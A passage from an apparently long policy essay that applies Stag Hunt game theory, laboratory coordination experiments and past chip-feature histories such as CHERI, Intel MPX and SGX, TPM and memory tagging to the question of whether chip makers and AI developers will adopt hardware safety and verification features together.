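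Regulation that sets stronger safety minimums for both firms can make the product safer and both firms better off. Each firm would like to invest more if it could be sure the other would not take advantage of it, and the rules provide that assurance. Laufer and colleagues describe such regulation as a commitment device.

Chip makers are not part of their model, but they also move first in a chain of firms. A rule that required only developers to document their training could lead a chip maker to supply weaker metering and leave developers to fill the gaps with declarations and logs. The comparison fails for features that software cannot replace. If the chip has no protected key, the developer cannot make up for it with more effort, and developers could not meet a rule that applied only to them.

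CNAS proposes an incentive instead of a mandate. It recommends that the US Commerce Department define hardware features that would exempt chips from new export restrictions. For countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, for instance, the department could presume approval for chips with secure location verification and presume denial for chips without it. The department had already invited proposals in October 2023 for hardware that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities.

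Suppose such a licence is worth v to the chip maker as long as the feature is on the chip. It has the same effect as a subsidy for the chip maker, so joint adoption becomes risk-dominant when v is above 1. If v is above 9, the chip maker builds the feature whatever it expects the developer to do. If the licence is valid only when customers use the feature, it adds to the chip maker's gain from joint adoption but does not reduce its loss from building alone. Joint adoption is then risk-dominant when (1 + v) × 4 > 9, which means v must be above 1.25. The difference between the two thresholds is small in this example, and a licence tied to use gives the chip maker a reason to make the feature practical for developers.

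For location verification, a licence tied to the hardware may be enough, since the developer doesn't have to write any software. Features that check training still need the developer's cooperation. CNAS gives some grounds for optimism that developers will cooperate, because leading ones have said they need better physical security and confidential computing to protect their models. Such statements pass Aumann's test fairly well, since a developer with no use for the protection would gain little if chip makers provided it.

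A chip maker would still have to trust the government. By the time a new chip is ready, officials may have tightened the rules or decided that the feature is not secure enough. The government decides after the chip maker has spent its money, like a customer that renegotiates the price. Guaranteeing a licence in advance for any chip that passes a published test would make the investment much safer, but would also limit the government's freedom to respond if someone later found a way around the feature.

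## Laboratory experiments on Stag Hunts

Since the early 1990s, economists have paid people to play Stag Hunts in laboratories, partly to find out whether they settle on the risk-dominant outcome. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data from eight of these experiments and reported a new one. The pooled data cover 970 people who played 18 versions of the game. Players could not send messages, and their partners changed during the session. Stag was risk-dominant in only two versions, and in both, most people were choosing it by the eighth round. In versions with an adoption threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, the share choosing stag in that round ranged from 0% to 90%.

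In the new experiment, 70 students at Brown University played 16 Stag Hunts side by side on one screen, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In every game, both players got 90 points if they both chose stag and 60 if they both chose hare. If they chose differently, the hare player got b points and the stag player got c. Across the games, b ranged from 25 to 85 and c from 10 to 40. One randomly chosen game counted for payment, at $35 per 100 points.

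Dal Bó and colleagues measure how safe stag is by the size of its basin of attraction. This is the highest probability of the other player choosing hare that still leaves stag the better choice, so it equals one minus the adoption threshold. The table gives the results for ten of the 16 games.

| b | c | Basin of stag | Adoption threshold | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
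| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 40 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 84% | 96% |
| 25 | 20 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 73% | 91% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 56% | 36% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

People chose stag more often when it was risk-dominant, and this difference grew as they gained experience. With a threshold of 0.31, 96% of the student participants ended up choosing stag. At a similar threshold of one third, Vineyard and colleagues expected designers to choose spiking networks only a third of the time.

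Even so, Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose stag. With b at 45 and c at 20, stag was risk-dominant, but only 40% chose it in the last round. With b at 25 and c at 10, the share choosing stag rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Several sessions in the pooled data reached 100% stag even though hare was risk-dominant. The journal version, *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games* (2021), makes only the weaker claim that risk dominance leaves a lot of variation unexplained.

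Seeing 16 games on one screen may itself have discouraged people from choosing stag. When other students played just one of the games (b at 65, c at 20, threshold 0.62), the share choosing stag rose with experience to a high level, whereas in the 16-game version it fell to 20%. In an earlier experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio, groups of eight played 75 Stag Hunts in which the payoffs changed every round. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reports that about 90% of choices in the last ten rounds were stag, even when hare was risk-dominant. This result is encouraging because a chip maker and a developer also face a slightly different game with each chip generation, although they will play far fewer than 75.

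By the last round in the Brown data, cutting the loss from hunting stag alone by 3 points had raised the share of stag choices by about 8 percentage points, while raising the loss from abandoning joint stag by 3 points had raised it by only about 4.5. The two changes move the threshold equally at the average payoffs in that experiment. If firms behave similarly, guarantees that insure a chip maker's stranded cost would help more than we would expect from the threshold alone.

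### When hare is the risk-dominant choice

The prediction that companies will fail to adopt chip safety features together concerns Stag Hunts in which hare is risk-dominant. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) collected 182 sessions from ten experiments, all using games in which either hare was risk-dominant or neither choice was. In the average session, 61% of players chose stag in the first round and 37% in the last. But in 18% of the sessions, at least four in five players were still choosing stag at the end.

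Silva argues that people also care about how much better joint stag is than joint hare, which doesn't affect the threshold. The clearest evidence comes from two games in an experiment by Kendall. In both, a player loses 13 points by hunting stag alone and 11 by abandoning joint stag, so the threshold is 0.54. But joint stag gives only 1 point more than joint hare in the first game, and about 70 more in the second. After 75 rounds, 50% chose stag in the first game and 88% in the second.

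In theory, the larger joint gain shouldn't have mattered, just as public trust in AI didn't matter in the earlier example. But there were only four sessions of each game, and in the first game one session ended with everyone choosing stag and another with almost everyone choosing hare.

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) kept the threshold at 0.8 and varied how much a player lost by choosing wrongly. Each of 192 students played one of three games for 75 rounds. With a lone stag player's payoff set to zero, joint stag pays 45 in every game, and the other payoffs are as follows.

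| Game | Hare payoff if the other hunts stag | Hare payoff if the other hunts hare | Loss from leaving joint stag | Loss from hunting stag alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest mistakes | 35 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Middle | 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Cheapest mistakes | 42 | 12 | 3 | 12 |

*Coordination in games with incomplete information* (McDaniel, 2011) summarises the finding that people ended up choosing hare more often when a wrong choice lost them more. In Silva's figures, the share choosing stag across the three games fell from 63% in the first round to 24% in the last.

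Players may have chosen hare for reasons other than the loss from mistakes. In the game with the largest loss, joint stag is worth only 5 more than joint hare, compared with 33 in the game with the smallest, so players may have seen little to gain from stag. Hare is also steadier in the first game, where it pays 35 or 40 depending on the other player's choice. Dubois and colleagues later tried to separate these effects. McDaniel reports that their players chose hare more often when its payoff depended less on the other player, relative to stag's, and that larger losses from mistakes had no separate effect. This counts against joint adoption of chip features, because business as usual is worth about the same to a chip maker whatever software a developer writes.

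### Past failure

Chip makers and developers start from non-adoption, and in many experiments groups that start at the worse outcome stay there. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* (Al-Ubaydli, 2009) tests whether the bad start is the cause. In its version of the game, seven people each chose between a safe option that paid 3 and a risky one that paid 5 if most of the group chose it and 1 otherwise. After two rounds, the experimenter split six of the seven into two groups of three for a final round. All six groups with a good history stayed at the better outcome, and all six with a bad history stayed at the worse one.

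In other sessions, three humans played the first two rounds with four computer players, which all made the same randomly picked choice. The humans then played the last round alone. All nine groups with a good history again stayed at the better outcome, but only three of the ten with a bad history stayed at the worse one. So a bad start did some harm, though much less than the results from the all-human groups suggested.

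Al-Ubaydli argues that groups often fail because of who is in them. In a separate test, people who chose the safe option in the first round proved more averse to risk, and such people would keep choosing it whatever had happened before. Dal Bó and colleagues found less evidence that attitudes to risk matter. They paid some students in lottery tickets, which in theory removes the effect of those attitudes, and these students behaved almost exactly like the rest.

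An earlier failure of a chip feature would probably affect later decisions more than the computers' choices affected players in Al-Ubaydli's experiment. The players knew the computers' choice was random, so they could learn nothing from a bad history about the people they would play with next. When a developer ignores a chip feature, the chip maker learns something about that developer. The experiment does suggest asking why the feature failed. If the cause was an accident of timing, a new attempt has a fair chance, but if the feature was slow or nobody needed it, that problem will remain.

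Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Weber in which small groups learned to coordinate and then admitted new members one at a time. Groups that grew slowly and told newcomers about the group's record could keep the good outcome at sizes where groups usually fail. A chip maker that needs several developers to take part might therefore do better to start with just one.

### Messages before the choice

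In the experiment reported in *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), two players each earned 1,000 points if both chose stag. A player who chose hare earned 800 whatever the other did, and one who chose stag alone earned nothing. Without messages, the share choosing stag fell from 57% in the first round to 3% in the last, by Silva's count. When both players could announce their intentions, both always chose stag. When only one could, they still often failed to coordinate, probably because the sender got no reply and still had to guess what the other player would do.

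Nobody gains by misleading anyone in that game. In the version where Clark and colleagues found agreements to be fragile, a hare player gets 900 if the other hunts stag and 700 otherwise, so a player who plans to hunt hare gains by persuading the other to hunt stag. Without messages, the share choosing stag in their experiments fell from 43% to 10%. They also tried payoffs that removed the incentive to mislead, and McDaniel quotes their finding that many players then used messages to agree on hare, which suggests that people who understand each other may still prefer the safe option.

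Charness tested one-way written messages and found that players coordinated better when they sent the message before choosing than when they chose first and then described their choice. This supports Farrell's reply to Aumann. As in the message-first version, a developer requests a chip feature before making its choice.

Knowing a partner's past actions also helps players coordinate. Devetag and Ortmann report that in experiments by Duffy and Feltovich, credible messages helped more than this information did. Giving players both worked best, since they could then catch a partner who had lied.

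McDaniel's own experiment more closely resembles the situation of a chip maker that doesn't know how useful a feature will be to a developer. In it, 150 students played 16 rounds with the same partner. Each round was either a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma. One player knew which game it was, while the other knew only that one of the two games had a 70% chance of being played. In some sessions, the informed player could first send a one-word message about their intended move.

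The table shows how often both players chose the cooperative action. Joint cooperation was the risk-dominant outcome of the Stag Hunt in game 2, where the threshold was 0.4, but not in game 1, where it was 2/3.

| What the uninformed player knew | Game | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of a Stag Hunt | 1 | 42% | 32% |
| 70% chance of a Stag Hunt | 2 | 35% | 85% |
| 70% chance of a Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 25% | 16% |
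| 70% chance of a Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 6% | 68% |

Messages greatly increased cooperation in game 2 but had no effect in game 1. Without messages, people cooperated no more in game 2 than in game 1, so risk dominance alone was not enough to increase cooperation. Informed players in game 2 usually announced that they would cooperate, and mostly did so even when they knew the round was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Having the same partner for 16 rounds probably encouraged this. McDaniel's results don't show whether messages worked in game 2 because cooperation was less risky or because the messages were more believable, since both were true in that game's Stag Hunt rounds.

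This suggests that talks between a chip maker and a developer are likely to succeed once a contract or subsidy has lowered the thresholds, but may achieve little before then.

### Investing before the hunt

*Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025) reports the laboratory experiment closest to paying for a feature before knowing whether anyone will use it. One of the paper's motivating examples is Anthropic's work with Amazon Web Services on Trainium, Amazon's custom AI chip. The joint project is risky for both companies. The safe alternative is for Anthropic to rent generic computing power and for Amazon to use generic chips.

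In their experiment, 606 students at Purdue University played in pairs that stayed together for three rounds. Each round had two steps:

1. Both players decided whether to pay 15 points to improve the team's skill. Each investment raised the payoff from working together by a fixed amount, between 2 and 20 points depending on the match, for the rest of the match.
2. After seeing each other's investments, both chose between a team task and an individual task. The individual task always paid 73. The team task paid at least 87 if both chose it, and 17 to anyone who chose it alone.

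Before any investment, the threshold for the team task is 0.8, the same as in Cooper and colleagues' game, where players almost stopped choosing stag. In this experiment, people chose the team task 86% of the time. Investment explains some of the difference. If each investment adds 20 points and both players invest in the first round, the threshold falls to about 0.51. Seeing a partner invest also made people about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the team task, apparently because they took it as a sign of what the partner would do next.

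But investment cannot fully explain this, since some pairs never invested and still chose the team task nearly every time. Staying with one partner for three rounds probably helped, and the name "team task" may have helped too.

Pairs fell short mainly on investment. Players invested 65% of the time, more often when the return was high and less often as the match neared its end. 43% of pairs made the best choices throughout. Another 25% always worked together but invested too little, because each player ignored the benefit to the other. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model predicts underinvestment in chips and their applications for the same reason.

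The experiment doesn't match the chip case exactly. An investment cost 15 points, while choosing the team task alone earned 56 points less than the safe option. A chip maker's position is closer to the reverse, since most of the money it would lose if developers didn't adopt the feature is the cost of the feature itself. The experiment's investments are more like a published specification, a test board or trial software, which cost little compared with a finished chip and show the other side that the firm is serious.

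### From students to firms

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They argue that conditions that help people coordinate, such as talking and meeting repeatedly, are also normal in real life. This argument is partly convincing for a chip maker and a developer, but some differences between firms and the students in experiments suggest that firms may be more likely to fail to coordinate.

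Chip makers and AI developers deal with each other repeatedly, which favours adoption. In an experiment by Clark and Sefton, 60% of players chose the risky action in the first round when they knew they would keep the same partner, compared with 30% when partners changed. Nvidia and its largest customers expect to do business for years, so the 60% figure is the better guide to their behaviour.

Lawyers probably also help. Negotiation is two-way communication, which was enough in Cooper and colleagues' game, and a contract adds penalties for breaking a promise. But lawyers also make firms slower to promise anything. If both firms see little to gain, they can use the talks to agree to do nothing, as many of Clark and colleagues' players did.

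Higher stakes probably push firms towards whichever outcome is risk-dominant. Firms have far more at stake than the students in the Brown experiment, who earned about $34 on average. Larger sums make mistakes costlier, and players in Battalio and colleagues' experiment chose hare more often when mistakes were costlier. However, that experiment included only games where hare was risk-dominant, and Dubois and colleagues' results suggest that the effect may be small.

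Firms decide in teams, and the effect of this is harder to predict. Gill and colleagues cite work by Cooper and Kagel in which teams cooperated more than individuals in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But engineering, sales, security and legal departments may each be able to veto a chip feature. In a related game where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, groups of 14 to 16 people quickly fell to the worst of seven equilibria, while fixed pairs reached the best one. A feature that several departments can veto is therefore probably less likely to get built than one that a single executive can approve.

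Long lead times could make joint adoption either more or less likely. In many experiments, players took ten or more rounds to abandon stag, which is about an hour in a laboratory but would be decades for a chip maker. A firm's first decision about a feature is more like the first round, when people are more hopeful. But a chip that takes three years to design may be the newest model for only a year or two, and Gill and colleagues' players invested less when they had less time to benefit. A developer that is late with its software may decide it is no longer worth finishing.

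Two other differences make the experiments more favourable to cooperation than real life. The players knew the payoffs, apart from the uninformed ones in McDaniel's study, and in every Stag Hunt both players were sure to gain from hunting stag together. Chip makers and developers have to estimate what a feature is worth, and for some features one of them would lose by adopting. The payoffs in the Stag Hunts were also the same for both players, so these experiments did not test the rule that two unequal firms can adopt together when their thresholds sum to less than one. None of the experiments involved adopting an actual technology. The players in Al-Ubaydli's study chose between 0 and 1, although Al-Ubaydli mentions technologies that become more useful as more people use them.

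## Earlier chip features that depended on software

Chip makers have often designed features that did nothing until someone else wrote software for them. This section covers seven. Six concern security, and the seventh is a family of compact number formats that AI firms adopted together within a few years. Their histories show who moved first, what that firm stood to lose, whether either side gained anything without the other, whether one firm controlled both sides, and how long each feature took to become widely used or be withdrawn.

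Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and it is easy to explain each outcome after the fact. The cases also probably understate how often coordination fails. If a chip maker considered a feature but never built it because no software existed for it, there is rarely a public record.

### CHERI and the argument for public money

Programs written in C and C++ find things in memory with pointers, which are plain numbers. A bug or an attacker can alter a pointer so that the program reads or writes somewhere it shouldn't. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces pointers with "capabilities", which also record which stretch of memory the program may use and what it may do there. The processor checks each access against these limits. Arm's chief architect wrote in UKRI's *Digital Security by Design Mid-Term Report 2023*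 that the design could prevent about two thirds of the flaws that had led to security patches. But CHERI requires new processors, and developers have to recompile their software and change some of it.

In 2018 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, asked industry which problems it could help solve. According to Goodacre (2024), who directed the resulting programme, firms described "a failure in market dynamics" that kept them from introducing technology to block attacks. The programme, Digital Security by Design, began in 2019 with £70 million of public money.

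UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) gives two reasons for the funding. The first, which it calls a coordination problem, closely resembles the Stag Hunt. Hardware makers would not build chips for which no software existed, and software developers would not write code for chips that did not exist. The second reason is that buyers weren't asking for safer hardware, because few of them understood the risks. Bringing hardware makers and software developers together solves the coordination problem but does not create demand.

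The programme paid for work on both hardware and software. Arm, whose designs are in nearly all phones, built a prototype processor and supplied it on a test board called Morello from early 2022. Funded projects produced 31 pieces of software and tools. Private firms contributed more than £238 million, about twice the target.

Arm was then supposed to add CHERI to a standard processor design, which the makers of phone operating systems could use. By July 2025 the evaluators thought this unlikely in the medium term. Funded projects had moved software to CHERI by changing less than 0.1% of the code, but in a system of 50 million lines, 0.1% is still 50,000 lines that someone has to find, change and test. The evaluators judged that nobody would do this work without demand from a major supplier of phones or software. CHERI also had to compete for chip area with features that customers were requesting.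 *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), had already found that phone companies had relatively little incentive to adopt it.

All six businesses that answered a programme survey in 2022–23 called CHERI important for their future products and services, but no CHERI product was on sale when the evaluators finished their report. The survey answers, like a developer's request for a chip feature, were not commitments. Some of the harm from the delay fell on the people who had written the software, since they had no commercial chip to sell it for.

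CHERI has made more progress in microcontrollers, the small processors in sensors, vehicles and medical devices. Microcontrollers are cheaper to design, and many products that use them have little old code to update. In 2022 Microsoft published a microcontroller version called CHERIoT, which it developed without money from the programme. The chip company Codasip added CHERI to a processor design after a customer showed interest. In November 2025 another chip company, SCI Semiconductor, was waiting for its first CHERIoT chips from the factory and planned mass production for 2026, according to CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025). In May 2026 Microsoft described its use of the design in a blog post listed by the University of Cambridge.

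Even so, the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most adopters were still evaluating the technology, building prototypes or running early pilots, and that software was advancing faster than hardware. Finney's *CHERI Adoption Study* (2026) put the lack of chips, especially ones that can run Linux, at the top of an interim list of obstacles. The programme got much of the software written, but its wider use now depends on chip makers supplying the hardware.

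The effect of the public money is hard to judge because the evaluators could not find a comparison group and relied largely on interviews with people involved in the programme. The US defence research agency DARPA has supported CHERI since 2010, but 16 years later the design is still not widely used.

### Two features that Intel shipped and withdrew

Intel's Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) targeted some of the same bugs as CHERI, but Intel and software developers did not wait for each other to support it. Intel announced MPX in 2013 and shipped it in 2015. Linux developers added support before any chip had the feature. Their guide, *Intel(R) Memory Protection Extensions (MPX)*, says that no hardware with MPX was available in December 2014 and directs readers to software that imitated it. The main compilers, the tools that turn source code into programs, also supported MPX.

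Intel had also made it fairly safe for a developer to adopt MPX alone. Older processors skipped the new instructions, so a developer could ship the same program to every customer.

MPX did not work well. *Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2017) found that it slowed programs by about 50% on average. Developers were unlikely to accept a slowdown of more than 10–20%. The processor could hold the limits for only four pointers at a time. A program with more pointers had to keep the other limits in memory, and fetching one took two extra memory reads and several other steps. Between 3% and 10% of programs failed to compile or run, and 8–13% needed substantial changes to work correctly. MPX also did not protect against bugs in which a program uses memory it has already released.

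Developers could instead use AddressSanitizer, a free tool that finds many of these bugs during testing and needs no special processor. GCC, the main compiler for Linux, dropped MPX in 2019. Hansen, an Intel engineer, then removed the remaining support from Linux in *x86/mpx* because GCC no longer provided its part. Phoronix's *Gutting Out Intel MPX Support To Be Finished Up* reports that few developers had used the feature. For most developers, joint adoption was worse than the status quo, so the game was not a Stag Hunt and better coordination would not have saved MPX.

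Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early form of confidential computing, also arrived in 2015. The industry's copy protection rules required SGX for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs, as gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-ray playback on PCs* (2022) explains, and the software company CyberLink built its PowerDVD player to use SGX. Intel then left SGX out of its 11th-generation Core processors, which reached laptops in 2020 and desktops in 2021. Intel confirms that PCs with these or newer Core processors cannot play the discs.

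CyberLink concluded that supporting UHD Blu-ray discs on newer PCs was "no longer practicable", according to What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips*. Intel and CyberLink had both taken part, but CyberLink was still left with a stranded cost when Intel dropped the feature. Take-or-pay contracts protect a chip maker if a developer does not use a feature. A developer may in turn need the chip maker to promise to keep the feature for the next few generations of chips.

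Intel dropped SGX from its PC processors but kept it on its Xeon server processors. In *Rising to the Challenge*, Intel vice president Rao says that the company had shifted PCs to security technologies better suited to their uses, and lists cloud companies that sold services based on SGX, including Microsoft and Alibaba. Researchers had found numerous flaws in SGX by then, as Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* points out, but Intel would probably have dropped it from servers too if flaws had been the only reason. A more likely explanation is that cloud companies could charge their customers for the protection, whereas few PC owners had a disc drive to play the 4K Blu-rays that required SGX.

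This comparison is useful because the two markets had much the same technology but different private benefits. AI developers who want to protect valuable models are more like the cloud customers.

### Two features that Microsoft switched on

The no-execute bit lets an operating system mark a region of memory as data, and the processor then won't run any instructions stored there. AMD introduced it to PCs with its 64-bit processors in 2003, and Intel followed in 2004. Microsoft turned it on in Windows XP Service Pack 2 that August. Intel (2016) wrote that this and similar features had blocked all attacks that ran malicious code stored as data, although attackers found other methods, such as reusing a program's own code.

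Adoption was quick partly because neither side risked much. The processor needed only one extra bit in each entry of a table it already used, and AMD's customers had other reasons to buy a 64-bit chip. Most programs needed no changes, but some that generate code while running failed. On ordinary PCs, Microsoft therefore at first protected only Windows' own components and programs that opted in. Microsoft began requiring the bit in 2012, with Windows 8.

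Microsoft also supplied the operating system for most of the world's PCs, so AMD needed an update from only one software company, rather than thousands, to put the feature to use.

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) also depended on Microsoft for software support, and its adoption took about two decades. A TPM is a small security chip, or an equivalent function inside the processor, that stores keys and records which software a PC loaded when it started. It can sign this record for an outsider, which is an early form of attestation. PC makers began installing TPMs around the start of the 2000s. Microsoft used them for disk encryption in Windows Vista in 2007, mainly for businesses, but on many home PCs the chip went unused or was switched off. Microsoft required a newer version, TPM 2.0, in new PC models from 2016 and required it for running Windows 11 in 2021.

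PC makers could include the TPM before much software used it because the chip was cheap and some business customers wanted it. Software companies had little reason to write software that relied on a TPM, because they could not assume that a customer's PC had a working one. By 2021 many PCs already had the chip, which made it easier for Microsoft to require it for Windows 11. Software companies could then assume that a PC officially supported by Windows 11 had a working TPM, but people whose older PCs did not meet the requirement could not officially run Windows 11.

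Even if every PC has a TPM, outsiders may never check the chip's signed records of what the PC is running. Windows can use the chip for disk encryption and sign-in without those checks. A law that put training verification into every AI chip could have the same result, with developers using the hardware for their own security and nobody collecting the evidence.

Nvidia has some of the power that Microsoft had, since it writes the drivers and many of the software libraries for its chips. It could turn on a feature by default if the feature needed nothing from developers, but developers would still have to keep their own training logs.

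### Memory tagging at Apple and Google

Arm published its Memory Tagging Extension in 2019. The processor attaches a secret tag to each block of memory, and a program can use the block only if its pointer carries the same tag. When the system reuses a block that the program has released, it gives the block a new tag, so old pointers to that block stop working.

Arm licenses its designs to other companies, so it depended on chip makers to include memory tagging and on operating systems to use it. Google made tagging available on its Pixel phones in 2023, initially as an option for developers. *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2025) notes that GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system for those phones, also used tagging before Apple did. Most Android users did not have tagging switched on.

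Apple considered Arm's original version too weak. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains that the hardware did not check access to untagged memory, which left attackers a way around the tags. Apple worked with Arm on a stronger version, published in 2022, and then designed its A19 processors and operating system together. In September 2025 it released the iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air with tagging permanently on for the core of the system and more than 70 other processes. A later Apple table of security features groups the M5, a processor for Macs and iPads, with the A19.

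Checking tags takes time, so Apple used software to separate large blocks of memory and reserved the tags for small ones. Because Apple made both the chip and the operating system, its chip designers knew where the operating system would use tags. They could estimate how many checks the processor would have to make and design it for that load. Two separate companies would have had to share their plans to do this, and either could have changed its plans later.

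Apple also gave the feature chip area, processor speed and memory, and says it had never devoted so much of its chips to security. Makers of phone chips would not commit those resources to CHERI. Apple sells the whole phone, so it benefits if customers value the added security.

But controlling both the chip and the operating system was not enough at Google, which designs the main processor in recent Pixel phones and develops Android. Apple attributes the limits of tagging on Android to poor integration with the operating system, though Apple is a competitor. A company that controls both still has to decide whether the feature is worthwhile. Even with control of both, Apple spent about five years on the work, and other companies that make iPhone apps still have to choose whether to use tagging in them.

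### Number formats for AI models

AI firms and chip makers have coordinated well on 8-bit arithmetic, which makes models cheaper to train and run. Storing each of a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they need. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Using fewer bits causes larger rounding errors, which developers have to control by changing how they train. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made such changes to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic.

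Competing chip makers even agreed on a shared standard. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group, published a specification for "microscaling" formats, according to IT Services Circle's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It's Boosting China's Next‑Gen AI Chips*. AMD, Intel and Nvidia backed it, as did Meta and Microsoft, which buy their chips. In these formats, a block of 32 numbers shares one scale factor, so short numbers can cover a wide range of values. An 8-bit scale factor adds only 0.25 bits per number, whether the numbers are 8-bit or 4-bit. Nvidia added microscaling to Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's, according to LongPort's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?*. In 2025 Nvidia also trained a 12-billion-parameter language model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, but it used its own format instead of the shared one.

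When DeepSeek released its V3.1 model on 21 August 2025, it said that the model's scale factors used a format called UE8M0. A number in this format is unsigned and consists of eight exponent bits, so every scale factor is a power of two, which is simple for a chip to apply. DeepSeek said the format was for "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", Fortune (2025) reported. More than 2,800 Chinese stocks rose after the comment, according to Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*.

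In this case the developer, DeepSeek, moved first and did so publicly, so every Chinese chip maker could see that a leading customer was ready for this kind of hardware. DeepSeek risked little because the format was part of a published standard that Nvidia's newer chips already supported, so its work would still have been useful if the Chinese chips had arrived late.

In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports company figures of a typical 277-millisecond delay before a reply begins and about 118 yuan in revenue per chip per hour at off-peak prices. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the number format contributed, but DeepSeek can use them to measure what its work with a chip earns. Nobody can yet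 do that for a signed training record. The same software also runs on Nvidia's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026), so DeepSeek has avoided depending on one supplier.

Chip makers and developers seem to exchange technical advice readily when both can profit from it. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said in a podcast that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had visited DeepSeek, and that its engineers had suggested changes to the chip design to relieve a bottleneck in moving data. The story is second-hand, from 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), and the article's date for the visit, around 2024, is a guess.

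Money explains much of the difference between 8-bit arithmetic and safety features. Suppose 8-bit arithmetic makes a large training run 30% faster overall. A developer that would otherwise need 100,000 chips at $25,000 each could finish in the same time with about 77,000, saving almost $580 million. A safety feature that slowed the original cluster by 5% would waste less than a quarter of that amount.

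Each side can also gain something from low precision alone. A developer can save memory by storing weights in 8 bits, even on a chip that lacks 8-bit arithmetic. A chip maker can write much of the software itself, as Nvidia did for the H100, and the chip still runs 16-bit models for customers who aren't ready to use lower precision. The up-front cost and the risk of adopting alone are therefore small compared with the benefit, so the adoption thresholds are low.

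### Which failures were failures of coordination

The table compares the seven cases. Some of the dates depend on where one starts counting.

| Feature | Who moved first | What was at risk | Gain alone | One firm on both sides | Years to wide use or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI | A public programme paid both sides | Prototype chips, software with no chip to run on | Little | Only in Microsoft's project | Not in wide use after 16 |
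| MPX | Intel announced it, then software came before chips | Chip design, compiler and Linux support | Little | No | Withdrawn after about 4 |
| SGX on PCs | Intel | Chip design, then CyberLink's player | Little | No | Withdrawn after about 5 |
| No-execute bit | AMD | Almost nothing | Little | No | About 1 to use in Windows |
| TPM | PC makers | A cheap chip | Some, from business buyers | No | About 20 |
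| Memory tagging | Arm | Chip area and processor speed | Little | Yes, at Apple and Google | 6 to always-on use at Apple |
| 8-bit formats | Nvidia | Chip area | Yes, for both | No | About 2 to a leading model |

In a coordination failure, both sides would have been better off adopting together. MPX does not qualify, because the chip maker and software developers did adopt it, and programs ran much more slowly. SGX on PCs probably doesn't either, because Intel and CyberLink coordinated for several years, until Intel preferred to put its effort elsewhere.

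The years when the TPM went unused fit the Stag Hunt better. The chip worked and was cheap, but software companies had good reason not to rely on it while many customers lacked one. Once Microsoft required it, everyone could expect new PCs to have one.

CHERI most resembles the predicted failure, but a lack of coordination explains only part of it. If each side had only been waiting for the other, the public programme should have ended the wait by paying for a prototype and much of the software. Some microcontroller makers did adopt CHERI afterwards, but phone companies did not, even though Arm, Google and Microsoft had all taken part in the work and knew what the technology could do. The evaluators attribute this to the high cost of updating phone software and a lack of customer demand. The payoff from joint adoption may therefore still be too low for phones, and a subsidy that only reassured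 each side that the other would adopt would not raise it.

The same test can distinguish among AI safety features before anyone pays to coordinate their adoption. Developers could run a prototype on their own workloads to find out whether a feature is too slow, as MPX was, while its design can still change. If the overhead is low but developers hold back because too few chips have the feature, the TPM's history suggests that a requirement or a large customer's commitment could be enough. If the feature works and developers still don't want it, they are like the phone companies, and someone who benefits from the proof would have to pay them to provide it.

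## Attestation and training verification on today's AI chips

Nvidia has sold AI chips with confidential computing since the H100, so the chip maker has already adopted this feature. Its engineers started from a function that prevents people from copying films as a graphics chip plays them. They tried a partial version with Microsoft's cloud customers on the previous generation of chips and added the full version late in the H100's design. Nvidia gave selected users access in July 2023 and later released it generally, at first only for work that fits on one chip.

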